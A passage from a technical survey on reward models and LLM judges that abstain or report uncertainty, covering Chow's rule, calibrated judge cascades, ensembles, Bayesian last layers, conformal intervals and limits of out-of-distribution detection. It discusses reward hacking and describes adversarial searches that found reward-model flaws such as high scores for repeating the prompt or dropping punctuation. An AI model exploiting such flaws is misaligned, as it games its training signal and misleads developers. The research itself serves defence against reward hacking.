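Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a refusal has a loss of c, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. If p is the larger of the two probabilities for a pair, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The predictor should therefore refuse when 1 − p exceeds c, which is the same as p being below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Chow's rule declines when the reward gap is smaller than ln((1 − c)/c). For c = 0.2, it answers only when the larger probability is at least 80%, which requires a gap of at least ln 4, or about 1.39. For c = 0.1, the gap must be at least 2.20, and if c is 0.5 or more, refusing never lowers the expected loss. Suppose annotators prefer one response 95%, 75% and 55% of the time in three pairs. A predictor that always picks the favourite has a total expected loss of 0.05 + 0.25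 + 0.45 = 0.75. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule answers only the first pair, which reduces the total to 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.45.

An overconfident model refuses too rarely. If annotators split 70 to 30, the true reward gap is 0.85 and the model should refuse. A model that doubles every gap assigns 84% to the preferred response, so it answers, and its expected loss is 0.3 instead of the 0.2 for refusing.

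*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) also applies a fixed penalty to each refusal, but its predictor abstains when two inputs are close together, whatever the probability, because common classes of scoring functions cannot separate very similar inputs. For example, if a linear function's weight vector has length at most W, the scores of two inputs at distance d can differ by at most Wd. When d is tiny, the training loss is almost the same whichever input scores higher, so a low training loss does not guarantee the right order. The paper shows that, for such classes, no meaningful bound links the training loss to the ranking error unless the predictor may abstain.

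They then let the predictor decline every pair at distance γ or less. Call a function's excess loss the amount by which its average loss exceeds what we could get by choosing the best function in the class separately for each pair. For the hinge loss, a standard training loss that penalises any gap below 1 in the right direction, they prove that

excess ranking loss ≤ excess hinge loss / min(Wγ, 1).

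With W = 10 and γ = 0.01, the excess ranking loss is at most ten times the excess hinge loss. As γ shrinks to zero, the bound becomes useless.

In an experiment on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the loss without abstention was 8.33%. When the predictor declined pairs closer than 0.7, the loss was 8.25% with a penalty of 0.1 per refusal and 9.73% with a penalty of 0.3. These figures imply that it declined about 7% of pairs and would have misranked about 11% of those, only slightly more than its average. Distance was therefore a weak guide to error. It could even be misleading for text, because two answers that differ by one "not" may be close together and easy to rank.

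### A quota of refusals

Developers may find it hard to say how bad a refusal is compared with an error. They more often know how many pairs human experts have time to review. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026) therefore set a minimum share of pairs that must be answered and look for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the pairs it answers.

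The best rule orders pairs by risk, the probability that the ranker's answer is wrong. It answers the pairs with the lowest risk until it has filled the quota. If many pairs have exactly the risk at the cut-off, it answers a random share of them. Suppose that 60% of pairs have a risk of 10%, 20% have a risk of 30%, and 20% have a risk of 40%, and that the ranker must answer at least 70% of pairs. It answers the whole first group and each pair in the second with probability

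(0.7 − 0.6) / 0.2 = ½.

The error rate among answered pairs is then about 13%, compared with 20% if it answers everything.

A penalty of 0.3 for refusing would set the same cut-off, so the two approaches agree as long as the pairs stay the same. If every pair in a new batch has a risk of 40%, Chow's rule with this penalty declines them all, while a quota recomputed for that batch would still have the ranker answer 70% of them.

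Ferrara and colleagues estimate risk from the scores of an existing ranker and set the cut-off on held-out pairs. Setting the cut-off needs no labels because it uses only the ranker's probabilities. They tested the method on four datasets of search results, with target answer rates from 99% down to 70%. Accuracy on the answered pairs rose as the ranker abstained on more pairs, but stayed flat when it abstained at random. The actual answer rate stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the target.

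One minus the largest probability and the margin between the two largest probabilities both worked well as uncertainty measures. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, did worse than random refusal when combined with the Bradley–Terry model. With three possible outcomes, entropy can rank pairs differently from the risk of error. For example, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% have higher entropy than 50%, 47% and 3%, but a lower risk of error.

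The third outcome is a tie, which counts as an answer, so a predictor may do better to answer a close comparison and refuse one with a wider gap. Ferrara and colleagues use the win probabilities of the Rao–Kupper model and set λ so that equally scored items tie as often as pairs in the data do. If five pairs in seven are ties, λ is 6. For two items with equal scores, the predictor can then answer "tie" and be right 71% of the time. For a second pair whose scores differ by ln 6, or 1.79, the better item wins 50% of the time and the pair ties 47% of the time, so even the best prediction is wrong half the time. The predictor should decline the second pair first, although its scores are further apart.

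### From refused pairs to a partial order

Refusing to compare some pairs turns a total order into a partial one, provided that the remaining comparisons are transitive. They always are with a fixed cut-off on reward gaps, because if A beats B by more than 1.39 and B beats C by more than 1.39, then A beats C by more than 2.78. In *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention Based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) prove that thresholding probabilities gives proper partial orders for two standard ranking models. One of these, Plackett–Luce, extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists.

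These refusals can look like incomparability. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and A+ the scores 0, 1 and 2. With a cut-off of 1.39, it ranks A+ above A but abstains from comparing B with either. This matches the pattern of the small-improvement test, even though the scores rank all three responses. A developer who sees only the refusals cannot tell whether people find B incomparable with the others or slightly better than A and slightly worse than A+.

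Predictors that compare pairs directly may give inconsistent results. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Partial Orders*, train several rankers on random resamples of the data and measure support for "A above B" by the share of rankers that put A first. The rankers can disagree like the three groups of annotators in the earlier example, with two thirds support for each of A above B, B above C and C above A, so a simple majority cut-off gives a cycle.

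The method uses the lowest cut-off that avoids cycles, which keeps as many comparisons as possible, and then adds every comparison that follows from those it kept. In the example, the cut-off has to exceed two thirds, which leaves all three items unranked. If the rankers always put one item first and another last but vary the order of the three in between, the method keeps the top and bottom places and leaves the middle three unordered. A developer can raise the cut-off for more caution, but the added comparisons may have less support than the cut-off requires. With 80% support for A above B and for B above C, the support for A above C can be as low as 60%.

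### Judges that pass on difficult pairs

Developers often prompt a language model to predict preferences and call it an LLM judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets such a judge decline to answer and guarantees a minimum rate at which the judge's remaining answers agree with people. The method first needs a measure of the judge's confidence.

In tests by Jung and colleagues, the probability that the judge assigned to its own verdict was far too high. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, the calibration error was 0.217. They instead show the judge five choices by one human annotator and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict on the new pair, then repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4's calibration error to 0.095 and that of the much smaller Mistral-7B from 0.374 to 0.075. GPT-4's error still fell to 0.113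 in a control with random labels on the examples, so most of the improvement on this dataset did not depend on knowing the annotators' preferences.

The next step is to choose a confidence threshold, using a calibration set of about 500 pairs with human labels. The developer picks a maximum disagreement rate α and a permitted chance of failure δ, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a high threshold and find the calibration pairs on which the judge's confidence reaches it.
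2. Count how often the judge disagrees with the human label on these pairs.
3. From this count, compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution. The true rate exceeds the bound with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. If 300 pairs pass the threshold and the judge gets 20 wrong, the bound on the error rate is about 8.9%, which is below α, so the threshold can be lowered. If 350 pairs pass the next threshold and the judge gets 31 wrong, the observed error rate is 8.9%, but the bound is about 11.1%, so the procedure stops. Even if the judge makes no errors, at least 22 pairs must pass the threshold to bring the bound below α.

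The result is that

P(judge agrees with the human label | judge answers) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. To see why trying many thresholds does not spoil this, consider the first threshold in the sequence whose true disagreement rate exceeds α. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if this one passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange judges in a cascade. Each pair goes first to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5 if Mistral-7B abstains, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 also abstains. If all three abstain, the pair gets no verdict. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs on which earlier judges abstained, with a failure chance of δ/3. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays below α if all three do.

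They tested the cascade on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test pairs, with δ = 0.1. The last column of the table shows the results when they trusted GPT-4's stated probability and answered whenever it reached the target.

| Comparisons | Target agreement | Cascade's answer rate | Runs in which the cascade met the target | Runs in which GPT-4's stated probability met it |
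|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 42.0% |
| Chatbot replies (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot replies (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 2.4% |

On ChatArena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 80% agreement, a cascade without GPT-4 answered 68% of pairs and cost about an eighth as much as GPT-4 alone. But the guarantee covers only average agreement over all answered pairs, so a judge could meet it while agreeing with people on nearly every coding question and on far fewer ethics questions.

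Later work has extended the method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reruns the cascade on four datasets with newer judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, and a target of 85%. A learned confidence measure met the target most reliably, while GPT-4's stated probability never met it on two of the datasets. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which raises the answer rate and keeps the same kind of guarantee, but it leaves subjective judgments to future work. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates, which is closer to what best-of-N selection requires. It first finds a shortlist that very probably contains the response people prefer, then picks one response from it or abstains.

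Cascades save money more reliably than they improve accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cascade matched the best language-model judge on seven datasets at 6% to 47% of its cost. But on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, the cascade fell 3.0 points short of the best single judge, and 1.4 points short even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

### Using the probability as the reward

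Agnihotri and Kapoor use a judge's probability to train a policy rather than to decide when to decline. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters, built by their company. Its output layer gives probabilities for a fixed list of options. The judge reads a mathematics problem and an answer, but not the solution, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

They correct this number in two steps. Judges tend to favour an option because of its place in the list, so the judge answers once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and they average the results. They then transform the average p into the reward

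r = σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b).

The values a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 were fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and kept fixed during training. They turn a raw probability of 80% into a reward of 0.71.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. For each problem it wrote eight answers, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. After 100 steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured its accuracy on 500 separate problems.

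| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The ordinary judge was the underlying 27-billion-parameter model, with its next-token probabilities corrected in the same two steps. On the answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the decision model. But the final policies differed by 1.3 points, which is within the noise (the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1). The difference was small partly because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, so the policy could learn little from a judge's rewards there. The training method also subtracts the group's average reward, so an error that raises all eight rewards equally has no effect.

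Calibration got worse on a different set of 1,758 problems, which the policy mostly failed. The average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. A policy trained on these problems reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, though this difference was also within the noise.

The experiment used one policy and one random seed, and it tested mathematical correctness, which leaves no room for annotators to disagree. On two benchmarks of preference pairs, the ordinary reward model from the earlier test, after the same kind of correction, had lower Brier scores than the decision model (0.079 against 0.160, and 0.153 against 0.214). Correcting an existing reward model may therefore be the better starting point for preferences.

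### What a calibrated probability leaves open

A calibrated 50%, like a label of 0.5, can mean either a tie or a divided population. It can also mean that nearly everyone agrees about each pair, but the model cannot predict which response they prefer. For example, a model that outputs 50% for 1,000 pairs is calibrated if almost all annotators choose the first response in 500 of them and the second in the other 500. A model using Chow's rule abstains in all three cases, although better data would resolve only the last one. Several votes on the same pair would distinguish that case from the other two.

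The judges in Jung and colleagues' study seem to have declined a mixture of close comparisons and clear ones. The researchers collected three to five human votes on each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the judges answered and 82% on pairs they declined. Random voting would have given 69% to 75%, so people had a clear preference on many of the declined pairs.

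When data is missing, a model's probability may still be far from 50%. In the earlier example of two unconnected pairs, one model that fits the comparisons perfectly gives A a 94% chance of beating C, and another gives it 21%. If the held-out comparisons come from the same source, they contain only the same two pairs, so both models are perfectly calibrated on them. With a refusal cost of 0.25, both models give an answer under Chow's rule, but their answers are opposite. No correction fitted to these comparisons can show which model is right.

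The guarantees also assume that test pairs come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this by using different chatbots to write the calibration and test replies. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but at a target of 85% its answer rate was 55%, compared with 63% in the main experiment. Optimisation against the judge can change the distribution much more. Best-of-16 selection can make a response up to 16 times as likely as before. If a judge answers 60% of ordinary pairs and is wrong on 10% of those, its wrong answers make up 6% of all pairs. When one response in each pair comes from best-of-16 selection, that share is guaranteed only to be at most 16 × 6%, or 96%.

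The worst case requires selection to favour the judge's mistakes. If the judge's probabilities were accurate at every level, this would not happen when picking the highest-rated of several independent responses, because those rated at 95% would still be right 95% of the time. But calibration error is an average over all levels, so it can be low even when the highest probabilities, which selection depends on, are inaccurate. Before its probabilities were corrected, code that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge rated more than 90% likely to be correct was correct only 74% of the time.

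## Detecting responses unlike the training data

Chow's rule declines a comparison when the predicted probability is close to 50%. It helps little with unfamiliar responses, because their predicted probabilities are often close to 0% or 100%. In a noisy version of the earlier word-count example, a reward of 0.01 per word fits annotators' choices between responses of 50 to 300 words. The model predicts that 73% of annotators prefer a 300-word response to a 200-word one, and the data support this. For responses of 2,000 and 300 words, the reward gap is 17, and the model predicts that more than 99.9999% prefer the longer one. This gap is an extrapolation, so its size is not evidence that the training data included similar responses. Novelty rejection, which means declining because the input is unlike the training data, needs a signal other than the predicted probability.

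### Uncertainty that more labels would remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if more data would not. For example, an even split among annotators is aleatoric, while the unknown reward offset between two pairs of responses that no comparisons connect is epistemic.

A set of models that all fit the data can separate the two. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, gives the standard decomposition. If model k predicts probability pₖ and the average prediction is p̄, then

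p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of the pₖ + average of pₖ(1 − pₖ).

The left side is the total uncertainty about one annotator's choice. The variance is the epistemic part, and the last term is the aleatoric. If every model predicts 50%, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.20 of it is epistemic.

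Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context. The variance describes how much people's judgments differ, so it can be large for a familiar but divisive response and small for an unfamiliar one.

Most of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares give each response a reward r and an uncertainty u, and turn them into an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. A developer could use the same test to decide when to abstain, returning ⊥ whenever the intervals overlap.

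### A Bayesian last layer

The least expensive way to get u is to leave the language model fixed and treat only the final layer as uncertain. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector of features z, and the reward is θᵀz, a weighted sum with weights θ. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, the weights have approximately a normal distribution around their fitted values with covariance H⁻¹, where

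H = Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so close comparisons count most. The standard deviation of a response's score is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

and replacing z with the difference between two responses' features gives the standard deviation of their reward gap.

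The sum in H includes only the feature differences that annotators have judged. If a direction v is at right angles to all of them, every term in the sum gives zero when multiplied by v. This leaves Hv = λv, so the variance along v is |v|²/λ, the same as before training. For example, take λ = 0.1 and 1,000 comparisons that split evenly, each between responses that differ by one unit in accuracy and not at all in tone. The standard deviation in reward is then 0.06 for a one-unit difference in accuracy and 3.2 for a one-unit difference in tone. With a million such comparisons, the standard deviation for accuracy would fall to 0.002, while the one for tone would still be 3.2.

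This makes a Bayesian last layer good at flagging new directions but much weaker at flagging new distances along an old one. In the word-count example, suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons between responses that differ by 100 words. The reward gap of 17 between the 2,000-word and 300-word responses then has a standard deviation of 1.2, so the model gives a probability of almost 1 that the longer response is better. This happens because the formula assumes that the reward is linear in the features, and under that assumption the data determine the slope.

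The network can also map a strange text to nearly the same feature vector as an ordinary one, so that u is small for both and the strange text goes undetected. Because u is computed for each response separately, it also includes uncertainty from prompt features that both responses share, which the comparisons never vary. This uncertainty cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the two responses' intervals can overlap even when the data determine which response is better.

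In practice, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor w, as earlier work did, because H then doesn't have to be recomputed when θ changes. Since w is at most a quarter, leaving it out at least halves the standard deviation in directions with many comparisons.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task with some variation between them, such as different random seeds or samples of the data. Each member scores the response, and the detector outputs the mean and standard deviation of the scores. To save money, developers often share one language model among all the members and train only a small part separately for each. That part can be a small network on top of the language model or a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights spread through it. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It runs the model several times, switching off a random part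 of the network each time, and treats the results as an ensemble.

All these methods need a common zero point, because comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. Two ensemble members could rank all responses identically and still appear to disagree if one gives scores 5 points higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which centres the scores around zero.

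An early experiment showed that reward models with similar test accuracy can differ greatly. Researchers trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 3-billion-parameter reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time if they came from different pretraining runs. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs grew less alike, especially when the KL penalty was small.

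Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network overrated the responses that the others scored highest, whereas models from other pretraining runs scored those responses much lower. Summaries selected by the mean score of five models with different pretraining beat the initial policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when the judge was instead a language model that had not been trained on the preference data.

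### Searching for disagreement

If disagreement marks bad scores, an optimiser can look for it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. Its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

as long as R₁, the score from the model under attack, is above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt. Otherwise the policy gets a much lower reward. They found that λ had to be well above 1 (they tried 8 to 12). With equal weights the policy can succeed by finding responses that both models like and one likes more, and the success rate in a test with a gold reward model fell from 93% to 16%.

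The attacks targeted three reward models that did well on a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the policy's response higher than an alternative but the judge preferred the alternative. Four human annotators judged 50 samples for each method.

| Model under attack | A flaw the search found | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% |
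| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores despite gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The gap between the judges in the second row suggests that the gibberish may have fooled the language-model judge too.

These results show that disagreement can help find serious errors, but not that it is a good guide to quality in general. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models with different seeds on the choices of a gold model and compared their disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. Part of the stronger correlation may come from the search for adversarial responses. The search keeps the first model's score high, so more disagreement mostly means a lower score from the second model, whose scores are a reasonable measure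 of quality. These numbers support a detector with a high threshold better than a reward that falls with every small increase in disagreement.

### Comparing methods on accuracy and uncertainty

Most studies of uncertain reward models adopt a single method and test how well the final policy performs, so a good result could come from the uncertainty estimates or from something else in training. *RewardUQ* tests the estimates directly. It compares four methods:

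- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, applied to the reward implied by a policy trained directly on comparisons
- a Bayesian last layer

The base models were Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a set of reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, which their developers had built from Qwen 3 with about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. (They limited the LoRA and dropout methods to 4 billion parameters because of their cost.)

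Accuracy alone ignores the intervals, and a method can look well calibrated by making its intervals very wide. The main score therefore rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. If a is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs on which the model is confidently right and confidently wrong, the score is

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

A model with 80% accuracy scores 0.8/0.84 − 0.2/0.36, or about 0.40, if it is confident about every pair. If it is instead confidently right on 50% of pairs and confidently wrong on 5%, it scores about 0.46, because making fewer confident errors outweighs giving fewer confident correct answers. The constant 0.2 reflects a judgment about how to balance accuracy against confidence, and a developer who cares more about avoiding errors might choose another score.

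The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting model had more effect than the choice of method, especially for these two methods, which cannot change the features they receive. Both did far better when the starting model was already a reward model. Larger models helped less than one might expect, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

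Calibration was reasonable for most methods, though interval errors rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters. The interval calibration measure counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds, so it cannot detect needlessly wide bounds. More importantly, RewardBench is a fixed set of pairs whose responses were not optimised against the tested models, and the study excluded reinforcement learning by design. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which detector would work best against a policy optimised to exploit the detector's errors.

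### Quantile regression and conformal intervals

A network can also learn the interval directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, published in June 2026, train a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating that a response would get. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the value that the rating stays below 90% of the time. For quantile level τ and a rating that exceeds the prediction by e, the training loss is

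τ · max(0, e) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −e).

At τ = 0.9, a prediction one point too low has a loss of 0.9 and a prediction one point too high has a loss of 0.1, so the average loss is lowest when 10% of ratings lie above the prediction. The median serves as the reward.

The predicted quantiles may be wrong, so the method adjusts them by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set the width of an interval. Suppose that the quantiles divide the scale into ten intervals, each meant to contain a tenth of the ratings, and that the target is 90% coverage. (Coverage here means the share of ratings that fall inside their intervals.)

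1. For each held-out response, find the narrowest block of one interval, of two adjacent intervals, and so on, and record the smallest number of intervals whose block contains the actual rating.
2. Sort these numbers. With 999 held-out responses, take the 900th smallest.
3. If that number is 9, give each new response the narrowest block of nine adjacent intervals.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its number is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 1,000. So it is among the lowest 900 at least 90% of the time, and its rating then lies inside the block. This last step requires the blocks to be nested, so that a wider block contains the narrower ones. The proof does not require the predicted quantiles to be accurate.

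The method needs numerical ratings to check its intervals against, but ordinary comparisons do not reveal the reward of either response. The coverage guarantee is also only an average over all responses. Intervals with 90% coverage could miss the rating of every response of a particular kind if that kind makes up at most 10% of the held-out set. If policy training raised its share to 80%, coverage could fall to 20%. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for nearly every individual response as data accumulate, but only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and the new responses still come from the same distribution.

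The interval does not necessarily widen on unfamiliar responses. The loss trains the network to match the spread of ratings in its training data, so on responses unlike that data the predicted spread is an extrapolation, just as the predicted reward is. An unfamiliar response can therefore get a high score with a narrow interval.

To test the method on three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest predicted uncertainty and measured how well the model predicted the ratings of those responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

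| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Quantile and conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Each method picks its own half, so some of the difference may come from how much the ratings in that half vary. The mean squared error is less affected by this and also favoured the new method, though only slightly on HelpSteer (0.387 against 0.396).

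Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking and improves alignment of the final policy, but their experiments measure only the prediction of ratings on fixed datasets. They leave broader tests with online training to future work. They also warn that the held-out set comes from the training distribution and that severe distribution shift during policy optimisation may make the method less reliable. Developers would most want to detect unfamiliar responses during such a shift.

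### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to ensembles is that their members may agree because they all make the same mistake. The members are usually trained on the same comparisons and use the same kind of network, and they often start from the same pretrained model. In the word-count example, a hundred models trained on different samples of the comparisons would all prefer the 2,000-word response.

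Eisenstein and colleagues found several real cases in which an ensemble of reward models failed to stop responses from drifting away from the training data. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original. When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The same drift appeared when they trained against individual members of the ensemble. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way.

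One way to reduce shared errors is to make the ensemble members more different. Separate pretraining runs helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments but did not remove the shared errors, probably because the runs used the same architecture and samples from the same text corpus. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made of several merged experts, reviews other attempts. One study found that ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differ only in a final linear layer, and another stressed diversity in the reward signals. A third averaged the weights of models trained under different conditions, which improved reliability on unfamiliar data. Because averaging weights produces a single model, it may reduce errors but leaves no disagreement for a detector to use.

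Bukharin and colleagues respond by finding the errors and training on them. They add about 1,000 pairs to the data, with the adversarial response labelled as worse, then train a new reward model and repeat. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks, and policies could train two to three times as long before their quality fell. The process used about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. It needs no new human labels, which saves money but means that a good response is mislabelled in the training data if the second model wrongly scores it low. They acknowledge that the method still has the original problem, because the search cannot find a bad response that every model scores highly.

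A detector that directly measures distance from the training comparisons may answer the objection better, and Eisenstein and colleagues recommend this approach for future work. The Bayesian last layer partly does this, since its uncertainty grows with distance even when no second model gives a different score. But it measures distance in the features of a single pretrained network, and the word-count example shows how slowly its uncertainty can grow.

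### The limits of learning what is unfamiliar

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that no algorithm can, in general, learn to flag unfamiliar responses from examples of familiar ones alone. In the paper's model, the learner sees examples only from a familiar distribution and is then tested on a mixture of that distribution and an unfamiliar one, in unknown proportions. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes close to the best detector in its class for every permitted pair of distributions and every mixture.

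If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions may overlap, learning the best detector is impossible for any class that has more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. Suppose the familiar source produces a certain response 1% of the time and the unfamiliar source produces it 10% of the time. If 5% of test inputs come from the unfamiliar source, this response is more likely to have come from the familiar one (0.95% against 0.5%), so the best detector accepts it. If half do, the response is ten times more likely to have come from the unfamiliar source, so the best detector rejects it. The training examples are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which detector is best.

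Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable, even when the familiar and unfamiliar sources do not overlap, for a class of finite VC dimension that can reject any given input and accept arbitrarily many inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to detectors of any kind, even if the number of examples may depend on the distributions. Any finite sample fits infinitely many familiar sources, so an input missing from the sample may be one that the familiar source has not produced yet or one that only the unfamiliar source can produce.

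Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts nearly all familiar ones once it has seen enough examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and one of them has a suitably smooth density. In both cases, the developer can know in advance how many examples are enough if the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size.

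Policy training does not fit these assumptions well. The optimal policy under a KL penalty only reweights the reference policy's texts, so in principle familiar and unfamiliar responses overlap completely.

Still, developers have two advantages over the learner in these theorems. They can sample responses from the new policy before deciding what to reject, as Rejectron requires. They also need to catch only the unfamiliar responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. The model may well score a poem about a new subject correctly, in which case rejecting the poem would gain nothing. The theorems rule out a detector that works without assumptions, but a detector may still be useful for a particular reward model and policy.

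### Attaching an uncertainty or refusing a score

In use, all the reward models described here score every response, including unfamiliar ones, and attach a standard deviation, an interval or a set of rival scores. *RewardUQ* reports that other researchers use such estimates to limit over-optimisation, either by penalising uncertain responses or by filtering them out. Filtering is the closest to abstention, but the training program discards the response only after the reward model has scored it. Jung and colleagues' judges do withhold verdicts, but they do so when confidence in a preference is low, not when a response is unfamiliar.

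A reward model can abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but the right threshold is hard to choose. Without any labels, a developer can set one that rejects 5% of ordinary responses. Measuring how many bad scores still pass requires human judgments of the new policy's responses, and the result may change once training continues.

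## What training does with a withheld or uncertain score

Policy training needs a number for every sampled response. If the reward model returns ⊥, the training program can drop the response, substitute a fallback value, or ask a stronger judge or a person. If the reward model gives an uncertain score instead, the program can lower it. Each choice affects how often the policy later writes the kind of response that the reward model doesn't score.

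### Dropping a response or a pair

In best-of-N selection a dropped candidate cannot win, so dropping it is the same as scoring it minus infinity. In reinforcement learning the effect is much milder, because many algorithms judge a response only against others to the same prompt. In the version that Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, the policy writes K responses, and the advantage of response i is

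Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average score of the other K − 1 responses).

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose three of four responses score 1, 2 and 6, and the reward model abstains on the fourth.

| Score | Advantage if the program drops the refused response | Advantage if it scores the refused response 3, the mean of the others |
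|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2.67 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.33 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| ⊥ | None | 0 |

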